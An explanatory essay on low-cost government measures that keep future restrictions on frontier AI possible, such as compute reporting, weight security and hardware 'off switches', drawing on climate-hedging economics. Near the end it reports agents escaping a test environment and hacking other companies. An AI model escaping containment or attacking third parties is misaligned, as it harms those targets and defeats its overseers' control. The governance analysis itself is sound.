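# Low-cost measures that keep future restrictions on frontier AI possible

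## What a climate hedge is and what its AI counterpart would be

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. Laws often define them by training cost or by compute, the amount of processing used to train a model. People who study these models disagree about whether governments will ever need to limit them strictly. Some expect dangers that only slowing or halting development could contain, while others think ordinary law will be enough. A government that cannot tell who is right can pay for steps that limit nothing today but would make a later limit faster, cheaper or better aimed, such as a register of large training runs or a trained inspectorate. These preparatory measures protect the option to restrict, meaning a government's practical ability to limit AI development later, whether or not it ever does so.

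Climate economists faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when they tried to work out how much a society should spend on cutting emissions before anyone knows how bad warming will be. Several concluded that it should make small cuts soon. This early spending is a hedge, a modest cost accepted now to make a bad outcome, or the response to it, cheaper later. The comparison with AI fails in some ways that affect which measures to choose, so the climate argument comes first, in some detail.

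### Why a little early abatement can be worth buying

The argument for a climate hedge starts from uncertainty about damage. A central unknown is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy* (Yohe 2007) uses an estimate with a 30 per cent chance that sensitivity is about 1.5 °C and a 7 per cent chance that it is about 9 °C. Research should narrow that range, which is a reason to wait, but an economy cannot replace its power stations, cars and buildings overnight, and cutting emissions fast costs far more than cutting them gradually. A society that waits for the answer may then have to cut fast. Some early abatement, the economists' word for cutting emissions, insures against that.

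The comparison of climate policy to insurance goes back at least to *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (Manne and Richels, 1992), which modeled the cost of limiting carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. *The Greenhouse Debate* (Manne and Richels, 1995) described the task as finding a strategy that "balances the risks of waiting against those of premature action". The comparison also explains why uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The economist Charles Manski points out in Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* (2026) that nobody would buy insurance if people could foresee the future.

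A small first step is the right climate hedge only for some temperature limits. *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compares moderate emissions cuts from 1992 to 2002, made by saving energy, with aggressive cuts that also involve switching fuels. In both cases, the world then follows the cheapest path to its chosen temperature limit. With a climate sensitivity of 2.5 °C, the moderate start was cheaper for limits above 2.1 °C of warming, and the aggressive start was cheaper for limits below that.

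Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, put the cost of haste into a formula. In their model the cost of abatement at any time is proportional to

x² + D²A²

where x is the share of emissions cut, A is the change in x since the previous period, and D is the inertia of the energy system, in years. The first term is the cost of being at a lower level of emissions. The second is the cost of getting there at a given speed, and because speed enters as a square, spreading the effort helps a great deal. Leave aside discounting, technical progress and the growth of emissions. A cut made in one year then costs D²x² in adjustment. The same cut in ten equal yearly steps costs ten times D²(x/10)², a tenth as much.

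Existing models implied a D of about 20 years, roughly the life of cars and refineries. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years was more accurate, since roads and cities last longer than machines and new energy sources had taken about 50 years to get from 1 per cent to half of their potential. They ran the model with 20 and with 50. If planners know from the start that carbon dioxide must stay below 550 parts per million, the cheapest plan cuts emissions by 3 to 7 per cent in 2020. If they learn only in 2020 whether the ceiling is 450, 550 or 650, with equal odds, the best cut for 2020 rises to between 9 and 14 per cent, even though the average ceiling is the same.

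The rise occurs because being late for a strict limit costs much more than being early for a loose one. Starting in 2020 instead of 1997 adds 2 to 10 per cent to the total cost if the ceiling is 550. If it is 450, the late start adds 25 to 32 per cent with the shorter inertia and about 70 per cent with the longer. Ha-Duong and colleagues pointed out that inertia also makes premature cuts more expensive, but in their runs the risk of acting too late outweighed this. With the longer inertia and a 3 per cent discount rate, learning the ceiling in 2035 instead of 2020 raised the best early cut from 14 to 21 per cent.

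The case for early cuts depends heavily on one assumption. The *Working Group III* volume of the third assessment by the IPCC (the United Nations panel that reviews climate research) noted that governments in the model must meet the final ceiling at any cost. A planner under that rule must keep 450 within reach, however unlikely it is to be the right number. If governments could miss the ceiling slightly and pay for the damage, the case would presumably weaken.

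Yohe, Andronova and Schlesinger (2004) looked for the cheapest carbon tax instead. In their study, planners set a tax in 2005, learn the truth in 2035 and then adjust it. The best tax started at $10 per ton of carbon, about five cents per gallon of gasoline, and rose to $33 over the thirty years, according to the University of Illinois, where two of the three worked. Doing nothing for those thirty years would make it impossible to limit warming to 3 °C if climate sensitivity turned out to be above 6 °C.

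Yohe's later chapter uses the same model to estimate what the hedge costs if it turns out to be unnecessary. Planners begin in 2005 as though warming had to stay within 3 °C, learn in 2035 that it doesn't, and switch to a policy that suits what they have learned. They still gain about $106 billion in expectation compared with having no policy, and they lose money at none of the nine climate sensitivities he tried. Planners who aim for the best average outcome from the start, and also adjust in 2035, gain about $118 billion, so the unneeded hedge costs about $12 billion. If 3 °C is the limit, the costs are far larger. Fixing a ceiling of 550 parts per million in advance has a net cost of about $1.8 trillion and still leaves nearly a 40 per cent chance of passing 3 °C. A policy that planners adjust in 2035 keeps warming within 3 °C for about $535 billion.

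These figures are approximate. Yohe himself warned in an earlier paper, *Hedging and tolerable windows*, that results from global models are not believable beyond one or two significant figures. The same paper reports that a group of modellers who compared results mostly found that hedging, even against very bad but unlikely outcomes, added little to the carbon tax they would have recommended anyway.

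### Option value and irreversibility

The climate studies draw on an older theory about irreversible steps, meaning those that are impossible or very costly to undo. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility changes how a planner should treat uncertainty. If knowledge will improve, a choice that leaves the planner free to take the step later or not has a value beyond its expected payoff, called its option value, because the planner can use the new knowledge.

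In an invented example, a dam would bring in 10 but destroy a valley worth either 0 or 16, with even odds, and the planners will learn which next year. The valley is worth 8 on average, so building now gives an expected gain of 2. If the planners wait, they build only if the valley proves worthless, and then they gain 9 because the dam starts a year late. Otherwise they leave the valley alone and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 4.5 on average. Planners who consider only the valley's average value would build now, which is worth 2.5 less on average than waiting. Henry showed more generally that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take the irreversible step too often.

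In climate policy, both acting early and waiting can have effects that are hard to reverse. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, which favours early cuts, but money invested in clean equipment is hard to recover, which favours delay. In AI, a company that publishes a model's trained parameters cannot recall the copies, and a government that sets up a licensing authority may find that almost as hard to undo.

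Writers on options also warn against applying the idea too widely. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a model of how firms adopt AI, Tewari (2026) takes three conditions for a true option from a 2004 article by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal: a credible right to act later, a bounded loss, and a real decision still to come. A carbon tax that starts low meets these conditions fairly well. The state can raise the tax later, the loss is limited to the cost of the early tax, and the UN climate convention requires governments to review their commitments periodically in light of new science.

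Preparation for AI limits can fail each condition. If a statute lets a minister stop a training run but no official would know whom to call, the right has no practical use. The loss has no bound if a register of sensitive commercial facts can leak, or if an agency set up to monitor AI begins to prohibit it. If nobody is responsible for reading the reports and making decisions based on them, there is no later decision. Similarly, Tewari argues for pilots on the grounds that a firm gains from a small trial only through what the trial lets it do when the time comes to commit.

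### Abatement and preparation

The largest difference between the climate hedge and its AI counterpart is that abatement lowers the stock of carbon itself, while most of the AI candidates only make later action cheaper. A ton of carbon that a factory did not emit in 2005 is missing from the air in 2035 even if the government of 2035 ignores climate. Early abatement also makes later cuts cheaper, because it starts the slow shift to cleaner energy. A register of training runs leaves the models as capable as before, so if the government of the day ignores it, the spending yields only side benefits.

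The AI equivalent of abatement would be a limit on training or release that applied now. Some people want that, but it is itself a restriction and may be costly. In climate policy, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) argued for cheaper steps in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*. They thought emission targets were the wrong first move and that governments should give priority to research on cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical help for poorer countries. They had modelled moderate and aggressive cuts with a third person the year before, and were now recommending something close to the approach considered here for AI. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) distinguished instead between mitigation, which they likened to prevention, and insurance, which they likened to cure. Preparation fits neither category well, because it prevents nothing by itself and pays no compensation.

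Five preparatory measures come up most often:

- Compute reporting would oblige developers, or the companies that rent out computing, to tell a government about large training runs and the clusters of chips that carry them.
- Chip tracking would give officials a record of where advanced AI chips are, possibly with the help of chip location verification, a technical check that a chip is in or near the place its owner reports.
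- Evaluation and licensing capacity means the staff, tests and legal machinery with which a state could judge a frontier model and, if it chose, require permission for it; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already do such testing.
- Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about a dangerous failure or near miss within a set time.
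- Emergency powers would let a government order a developer to slow, suspend or withdraw a system at short notice.

In the climate models, decision-makers learn the truth on a fixed date and at no cost. Nobody has such a date for AI, and two of the five measures, evaluation and incident reporting, would provide some of the knowledge needed for the later decision. That is an advantage of these two measures if someone acts on the findings. The AI counterpart of D, the inertia of the energy system, is lead time, meaning the time between deciding to build a capability, such as an inspectorate, and having it work. If a government could set up a competent inspectorate in a month, it would have no reason to start early.

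### A test for each measure

The climate models have no direct way to price a register or a legal power, so the test applied below to all five measures is a home-made one, with ingredients borrowed from those models. A measure is worth buying when

p × q × S + b > c + m

On the left, p is the chance that a restriction later proves justified, and q is the chance that, if so, the measure still works and officials use it. S is the saving from having a timely limit instead of a late, clumsy one, and b is the benefit the measure brings whatever the risk turns out to be. On the right, c is the cost, including the burden on companies, and m is the expected harm from misuse. For a carbon tax, q is close to 1, because avoided emissions help without any further action by officials.

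In an invented example, a restriction has a one-in-ten chance of proving justified. If it does, preparation saves 60 units of money. The measure costs 2 units either way.

| Assumption added at each step | Left side | Right side | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure is certain to work (q = 1) | 6 | 2 | yes |
| It has an even chance of working (q = 0.5) | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Expected harm from misuse is 2 | 3 | 4 | no |
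| It brings an everyday benefit of 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | yes |

The verdict in the third row is fragile, because with everything else unchanged the measure passes again once p exceeds about 13 per cent or q exceeds about two thirds. Two officials could agree about costs, savings and misuse but consistently vote opposite ways because one puts the chance of justified restriction at 10 per cent and the other at 15. The fourth row shows that if b alone covers c and m, the measure passes whatever the value of p. It is then a no-regret measure, one whose benefits cover its costs even if the feared danger never appears.

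The test does not account for risk aversion. It treats a certain loss of 3 the same as a small chance of ruin with an expected loss of 3, but people who buy insurance do not, and a government that feared the worst case would give S more weight. The test also assesses one measure at a time, although the five affect one another. An emergency power is more likely to work if evaluators can identify which system to stop, so its q depends on which other measures the state has adopted. Adding up the five separate savings would be misleading because several of the measures would help with the same future restriction.

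Yohe applied to climate policy a method that central bankers use when they are unsure how well a tool works. William Brainard showed in 1967 that a policymaker unsure of a tool's effect should use less of it than one who knows the effect exactly. If the standard deviation of the effect is as large as its average, the unsure policymaker should use half as much. Yohe added a second tool and found that uncertainty about both is a reason to use some of each, favouring the better understood one. He also noted that the case for restraint is weaker near a threshold beyond which losses grow quickly. Alan Greenspan's Federal Reserve had acted on that exception in 2003, when it tried to prevent deflation that most conventional models did not forecast.

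## The case for building government capacity and restricting later

One version of the hedge consists only of preparation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) advise governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and to spend freely on the ability to regulate it well later, if that proves necessary. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow. Lempert and Hammitt gave similar advice on climate in 1993, recommending preparation first and targets later. Mackenzie Arnold outlined the idea in a talk a year before the essay, and the talk's announcement, Harvard Law School's *Radical Optionality* (2025), presents it as a third option besides doing nothing and regulating at once.

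### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock start from these premises:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will come of them, or how society should handle them.
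3. A technology with that much impact and with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

They don't defend the first premise. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version for the online publication AI Frontiers, allows fifteen years and asks readers to grant only a small chance. The third premise applies only if transformative AI arrives. If some oversight is inevitable once transformative AI exists, then for light oversight p, the chance that a restriction proves justified, is about equal to the chance of transformative AI. For something as drastic as a halt, p is lower, but the premise doesn't help estimate how much lower.

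The fourth premise is that a government will probably finish too late if it begins preparing when the danger is unmistakable. Winter and Bullock say that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models and sharing results, and draft flexible legal powers. They give no figures for any of these tasks, so anyone who thinks that a rich state could finish them quickly can dispute the premise.

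They argue against leaving AI to the market, though they have some sympathy for that view. They think that overregulation of nuclear power denied people cheap clean energy and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But they point out that nobody would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. If AI becomes comparably important in war, governments will step in, and an unprepared government may do so harshly and incompetently. Institutions have also been slow to recognise fast growth. The International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25 per cent a year, a rate that makes an industry nine times larger in ten years.

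Proponents of this approach argue against strict rules now on the grounds that governments predict technology badly and that rules are hard to change once made. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping shortly before personal computers made most of the law obsolete, while the hands-off approach to the early internet has worked out better. Two American examples are weak support for a general claim about governments. The proponents' own proposals could also be hard to undo, since an agency or a reporting duty can outlive its purpose just as a ban can. Their best defence is that a useless reporting duty does much less harm than a useless ban. That seems right for a handful of firms sending occasional reports, but less certain for an agency that starts looking for new work.

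### What governments should build

Winter and Bullock do not use the test's variables, so how the table sorts the nine items is an interpretation. In the table, q is the chance that a measure works when needed, S is the saving, b is the everyday benefit, c is the cost and m is misuse.

| Item | Term it should improve | Remaining cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to government and published safety plans | q and S | c: compliance work; m: leaks of company secrets |
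| Audits | q | c: more work than reporting |
| Whistleblower protection | q | c: some frivolous lawsuits; m: lost trade secrets |
| Information sharing | q and S | m: more people hold sensitive facts |
| Flexible rules and definitions | q | m: more discretion for officials |
| Evaluations of models | q and b | c: scarce specialists |
| Security of model weights | q and b | c: security spending |
| Hiring | q, for every other item | c: high salaries |
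| No broad override of state law before a federal rule | q | c: differing state rules |

Almost none of the measures on the list change p. The possible exception is securing model weights, which comes closest to abatement because thieves cannot misuse a model they never obtain.

Under the first two items, companies publish what they can reveal without harm, so that academics and campaigners can check it, and send the sensitive information to a government agency. Auditors judge whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether it is followed. An official who has read such reports for three years is more likely to recognise an alarming one, which raises q, and can write a narrower rule, which raises S. Better information also makes officials less likely to use a strong power by mistake, which lowers m for other measures in the hedge.

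Because companies write their own reports, Winter and Bullock want to protect employees who contradict those reports. California law already protects workers who report lawbreaking. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage that risk. Neither protection covers other employees who warn about a dangerous model when its developer has broken no law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They think a company that released such a model without warning would probably have acted legally but might still have done great harm.

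The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who tell an appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. American railway workers already have a similar right to report hazardous conditions. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to begin in August 2026, but people who report dangers that break no law generally remain unprotected. Whistleblower protections burden companies little unless they are so broad that departing staff can use them as cover for taking trade secrets. Their benefit depends on having an office that can understand technical disclosures and keep them secret.

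Sharing information takes practice as well as legal permission. Winter and Bullock suggest clearer antitrust rules so that developers can exchange safety findings through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They also want agencies to build secure channels with one another and with allies, as UK AISI and CAISI do when they test models together. Agencies that have never exchanged secret material will struggle to start during an emergency. Flexible definitions are meant to keep a law working as the technology changes. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model", since fixed thresholds in statutes go out of date quickly. They also favor if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs.

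Model weights are the trained parameters of a model, and anyone who copies them has the model. If tests show that an unreleased model can break into banks, a developer with secure weights can delay the release until the banks have repaired their systems, and a government can order the delay. Neither decision achieves much if a foreign intelligence service already has a copy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, concluded in his essays *Situational Awareness* that security at the leading companies would not withstand a serious Chinese attempt at theft. Securing weights therefore makes almost any later limit on closed models more likely to work, and it protects valuable property even if AI never becomes dangerous. It does not help with models whose developers publish the weights.

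Winter and Bullock propose detailed, voluntary federal standards for physical and computer security at AI companies. The government could make compliance a condition of grants and contracts, as the Department of Defense already does for its suppliers. It could also contribute intelligence about who is trying to steal what, and its decades of experience with classified information. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, goes further and includes protection of unreleased weights among the duties that companies must meet or face penalties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for mandatory security in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Voluntary standards look too weak here, because a theft is irreversible and a company with no federal contracts could ignore them.

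Hiring affects every other item, and Winter and Bullock call it the most important factor, including in their Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*). The UK gives its institute roughly ten times the funding that CAISI receives, and they think even that is far too little. They would raise pay, speed up recruitment, and create a reserve of private experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. In the EU, they would resist pressure to balance posts among nationalities.

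### Keeping state law until a federal rule exists

The last item is a request that Congress not preempt, or override, state AI laws. In June 2025 a budget bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. A later version cut this to five years, exempted some general laws and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

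Winter and Bullock object that such a step would be very hard to reverse. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a broad ban on state rules would probably last, and no federal AI law would soon replace the rules it removed. They want Congress to decide first how to handle a particular problem and then override the state laws on that problem, ideally in the same bill. Congress could even decide to deregulate, as it did for airlines in 1978. They say that in the past, Congress always settled its own approach to a new technology before displacing the states.

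Companies fear a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. Winter and Bullock think this fear is reasonable but that the problem is, so far, almost purely hypothetical. OpenAI's description of the laws in California, New York and Illinois supports them, since it emphasises how much the three have in common. One weakness in their argument is that a Congress that passes so few laws may also fail to preempt a bad state rule. They reply that preemption is usually included in larger bills, which makes it easier to pass than a separate measure.

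OpenAI accepts the same order of events and would have federal law preempt state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. Under its blueprint, federal evaluators could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If Congress enacted that framework and overrode state law on the same risks, states could no longer create that power themselves. Protecting the option to restrict therefore depends on how much the federal law covers when it overrides state laws, as well as on the order of events.

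### Spending almost without limit

The word "radical" refers to effort and expense. Winter and Bullock write that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort ...". They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being a waste, a 5 per cent chance of some good effect on the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over. At least two versions of the sentence on spending exist, because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes it with "an extraordinary amount" in place of "an almost unlimited amount" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*).

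Winter and Bullock do not adequately support the claim that a programme with a 5 per cent chance of success has an expected return of a thousand times its cost. Success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $2 trillion for a $100 million programme. A slightly better audit standard is useful, but it is not worth $2 trillion. They infer the value of one measure from the stakes of the whole transition. The same programme would break even, however, if success were worth $2 billion, which is much easier to believe when the danger is a theft of model weights or a badly aimed national restriction. The more modest conclusion that governments should pay for cheap preparation therefore still holds.

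The 95 per cent figure also rests on the assumption that failure does no harm. Suppose a register of training runs has a 5 per cent chance of doing some large amount of good and a 3 per cent chance of doing equal harm, perhaps because its contents leak. The net chance of good is 2 per cent. If the chance of harm is also 5 per cent, the net chance is zero, and raising the stakes does not help because the potential good and harm grow equally. Winter and Bullock do exclude counterproductive measures, and they recommend spending only where the net effect looks likely to be positive. A measure therefore has to pass that test before the size of the stakes can count in its favour.

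Without the condition, the reasoning would justify nearly anything. Some advocates of a ban on advanced AI similarly argue that a small chance of preventing extinction outweighs any finite loss. Winter and Bullock answer that restriction in democracies might not reduce the danger, since authoritarian states would continue, and that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. These fair answers show that enormous stakes cannot settle the direction of policy. Their list differs from a ban because it does little harm to innovation. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the institute's own announcement, is more careful on this point than the spending passage, conceding that some safety measures slow innovation and defending only those that do not slow it significantly.

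Money is also the easiest thing on their list of resources to find. In an invented example, an agency has 20 specialists and four projects, each of which passes the test on its own:

| Project | Specialists needed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | 15 | 60 |
| Running audits | 10 | 30 |
| Reading company reports | 5 | 25 |
| Writing security standards | 5 | 20 |

The four projects need 35 people. The agency does best by evaluating models and reading reports, for a benefit of 85, and leaving the other two projects undone. A larger budget helps only if it brings in more specialists. With five more, the agency could also write the security standards, which would add 20 to the benefit. This supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on hiring, but they do not say what a short-staffed government should drop. OpenAI comes closer to answering that by advising that CAISI get new duties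 only as its staff and funding grow.

Political capital is also scarce. Winter and Bullock advise people who favour strict regulation to support the list, because bans and international treaties have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That advice holds if modest and strict laws do not compete for political support, but legislators who have passed a transparency law may feel that they have dealt with AI. However, at least one company, Anthropic, supported transparency laws in several states and now asks for binding rules that build on them.

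### Misuse, democracy and concentrated power

Winter and Bullock expect critics to say that regulators who are given new tools will look for reasons to use them. They concede that nobody can rule out abuse, or guarantee agreement about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. They reply that it would be short-sighted to keep regulators incompetent, that elected bodies should supervise the agencies, and that none of the measures they list gives regulators much power. Bullock adds that public demand for regulation may surge anyway, in which case companies might prefer a regulator that can target its rules well.

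Clark endorses every recommendation but doubts this reply. He notes that a sufficiently motivated government tends to find a more forceful way to use a power than its drafters imagined. The forum post *gpt2 five years on* quotes his earlier argument that policy works like a ratchet because governments rarely give powers back. Winter and Bullock themselves object to early rules because they are hard to undo. In the test, this stickiness raises m, most of all for measures that give officials discretion. A duty to send reports is hard to turn into a prohibition, but an agency free to decide which companies count as "frontier" could bring firms under rules that the legislature never meant for them.

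Flexibility can also weaken democratic control. An agency that is allowed to skip public consultation acts faster but hears from fewer people, and US courts have been limiting how much rulemaking Congress can hand over to agencies. Winter and Bullock accept that governments must balance flexibility against democratic control, but they argue that unprepared governments risk an even less democratic outcome, such as a rushed and secret state project to build advanced AI.

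They take the danger of concentrated power most seriously, so they left wider emergency powers off the list. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation. As a safeguard, they suggest a law that lets officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, with benchmarks to check the refusals. They also distinguish capacities that mainly protect citizens, such as skill in safety testing, from capacities that a government could as easily use against citizens. That distinction is useful, but it depends on who runs the tests. A reader commenting on Bullock's article in AI Frontiers wrote that, after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, members of the Federal Trade Commission serve at the president's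 pleasure. The reader doubted that such an agency could keep an expert staff. If the reader is right, q falls for every item that relies on expertise.

### Industry support and the missing trigger

The programme suits AI companies because it postpones the rules that would burden them most. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, an interview with Bullock, has a segment on "industry convenience concerns". OpenAI's blueprint gives some grounds for this concern. It backs yearly independent audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and a permanent CAISI with better pay and faster hiring. It would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the agency is ready. But if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a staff shortage would weaken the check. Industry support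 makes these measures easier to enact, and it is no evidence that they are useless. But companies that support preparation now may still oppose restrictions later.

Another reader of AI Frontiers liked the separation between building the capacity to act and choosing when to use it, and called the choice the harder problem. Winter and Bullock say that governments should regulate when and if it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, but they do not say what evidence would make it clear or who should decide. If-then rules partly solve this problem, because legislators settle some of the decision before they come under pressure. These rules work only if someone can measure the condition, so they depend on evaluators who are already at work.

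Winter and Bullock's programme has no procedure for deciding whether the condition for using the option to restrict has been met, and the responses to Mythos Preview show how much that matters. Winter and Bullock use the model to argue for whistleblower protection, a preparatory measure. Amodei uses it to argue that preparation alone is no longer enough. He writes that Anthropic and others had concentrated on measures that preserve optionality because little else seemed possible. He now wants compulsory third-party testing of large models for cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government power to block or reverse a release on those four grounds. His motives are hard to judge, because he sells a competing model and would have to obey the rule himself. He disagrees with Winter and Bullock mostly about whether the condition has already been met.

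## The case for building the means to halt AI development

Winter and Bullock's programme would help a government recognise a dangerous model and write a sensible rule about it. It would do little to help a government stop a training run in another country or confirm that a run at home had stopped. Some people who are more afraid of AI think the purpose of a hedge is to give governments these abilities. They want the equipment, laws and agreements with rival states to be ready before a crisis.

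### The off switch

The most developed version of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that AI's present course will very likely end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They would prefer to halt frontier AI development worldwide, possibly for decades, but accept that there isn't enough political will for that now. They therefore ask first for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build it without using it, and without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

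Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to halt AI development. But an off switch would be expensive and open to abuse, so a person could agree with the principle and still oppose building one.

Inspectors would mainly have to watch chips, because frontier training uses many thousands of advanced ones. According to Clark's summary of a list by MIRI researchers, stopping AI would require governments to track chip shipments from manufacturers and distributors, build location tracking into the hardware, move computing into a small number of registered data centres and inspect them. In its *Summary* of Barnett and Scher's paper, written in 2026, MIRI also wants to restrict the publication of algorithms that would let someone build superintelligence with far less compute, and to steer key researchers towards safer work. Those two controls intrude much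 further into ordinary scientific work than a register of chips does.

MIRI expects the switch to lead to a halt in stages. An AI disaster that governments recognise as a warning might prompt a short pause, giving them time to negotiate a long moratorium. The United States could pause alone if it were confident that other countries' systems posed no threat yet, and could use its pause as leverage, but MIRI thinks an international pause would be safer and politically easier. A lasting halt would have to be global, with agreements on what is forbidden, how to check compliance, and what happens to violators. Narrow AI for medicine, for example, could continue. MIRI also warns that such a disaster may not come in time, so governments might have to act without one.

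Barnett and Scher guess that building the switch would take months or more if leaders decided on it tomorrow, and MIRI later estimated that it could take years. MIRI also argues for starting early because controlling chips is promising now, while the supply chain is brittle, and would become much less promising if the supply chain expanded first. In the terms of the test, q falls with every year of delay. Untracked chips are AI's closest equivalent to carbon already in the air, although they wear out much sooner.

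### Hardware that could enforce a stop

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, sort the tools for a halt into three layers and call the whole a Compute Pause Button:

- The technical layer puts limits into the hardware, such as a ceiling on the operations a chip will perform or a licence without which it stops working.
- The traceability layer follows chips from the factory to the data centre, with a global registry and identity checks on buyers.
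- The regulatory layer consists of export controls, production quotas and the legal authority behind the other two.

Each layer needs rules, enforcement and verification, as a tax system does. The tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for cheating.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would trigger the pause by compute rather than by tests of what a model can do, because tests miss dangers nobody has thought of, while officials can count compute before the model exists. They mention two common limits, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at the second limit would reach the first in 10⁵ seconds, about 28 hours, so inspectors would have roughly a day to notice a forbidden run. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires, so they would have experts revise the threshold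 when a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

Al Ramiah and colleagues liken their three layers to the legs of a tripod. By design, all three must hold, which is also a weakness. If each layer has an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is only about half (0.8³ = 0.51). For now 80 per cent is probably generous, since Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the political will or the technology is in place, and they say that the hardware changes in particular need more research. Winter and Bullock's measures depend on one another much less, since a government that only managed to secure model weights would still have gained something.

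A hardware switch also appeals to some people who distrust central control. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, believes technology has on balance been hugely good for humanity and that attempts to slow it cannot work forever. In *d/acc* (Buterin 2025), he says he would try liability law first. If he became convinced something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

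Buterin suggests that manufacturers fit industrial AI hardware with a component that lets it run only if it receives signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could authorize only all of them or none. Ordinary safety laws usually exempt armed forces, and Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. He also thinks that rules based on training cost become outdated. A 2024 California bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards a Chinese company trained DeepSeek V3, one of the best models of its time, for about $6 million.

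Buterin expects the capability to do developers little harm until someone uses it. But any one of the three bodies could shut down the hardware by withholding its signature. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or for political gain, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 3 per cent per year.

The switch would also take years to become effective, because existing chips lack the component. If the world's compute doubled every year and every new chip had the component, old chips would still supply an eighth of the total after three years, so a 90 per cent cut would become possible only during the fourth. Buterin calls the idea a stopgap, since he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

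### What the companies' employees asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies publicly supported having an option to slow down AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

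The signatories write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone together. Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those "technical and governance tools", none of which they name. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

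The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Support was thinner among rank-and-file staff. A first-day count reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* put the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's.

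Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Google offered only a general statement about developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and Meta declined to comment. OpenAI's endorsement is conditional. The company believes the world will need to pace AI at some point if progress accelerates enough. It hopes to contribute to work on the tools for doing so, though its blueprint would not let evaluators block a release.

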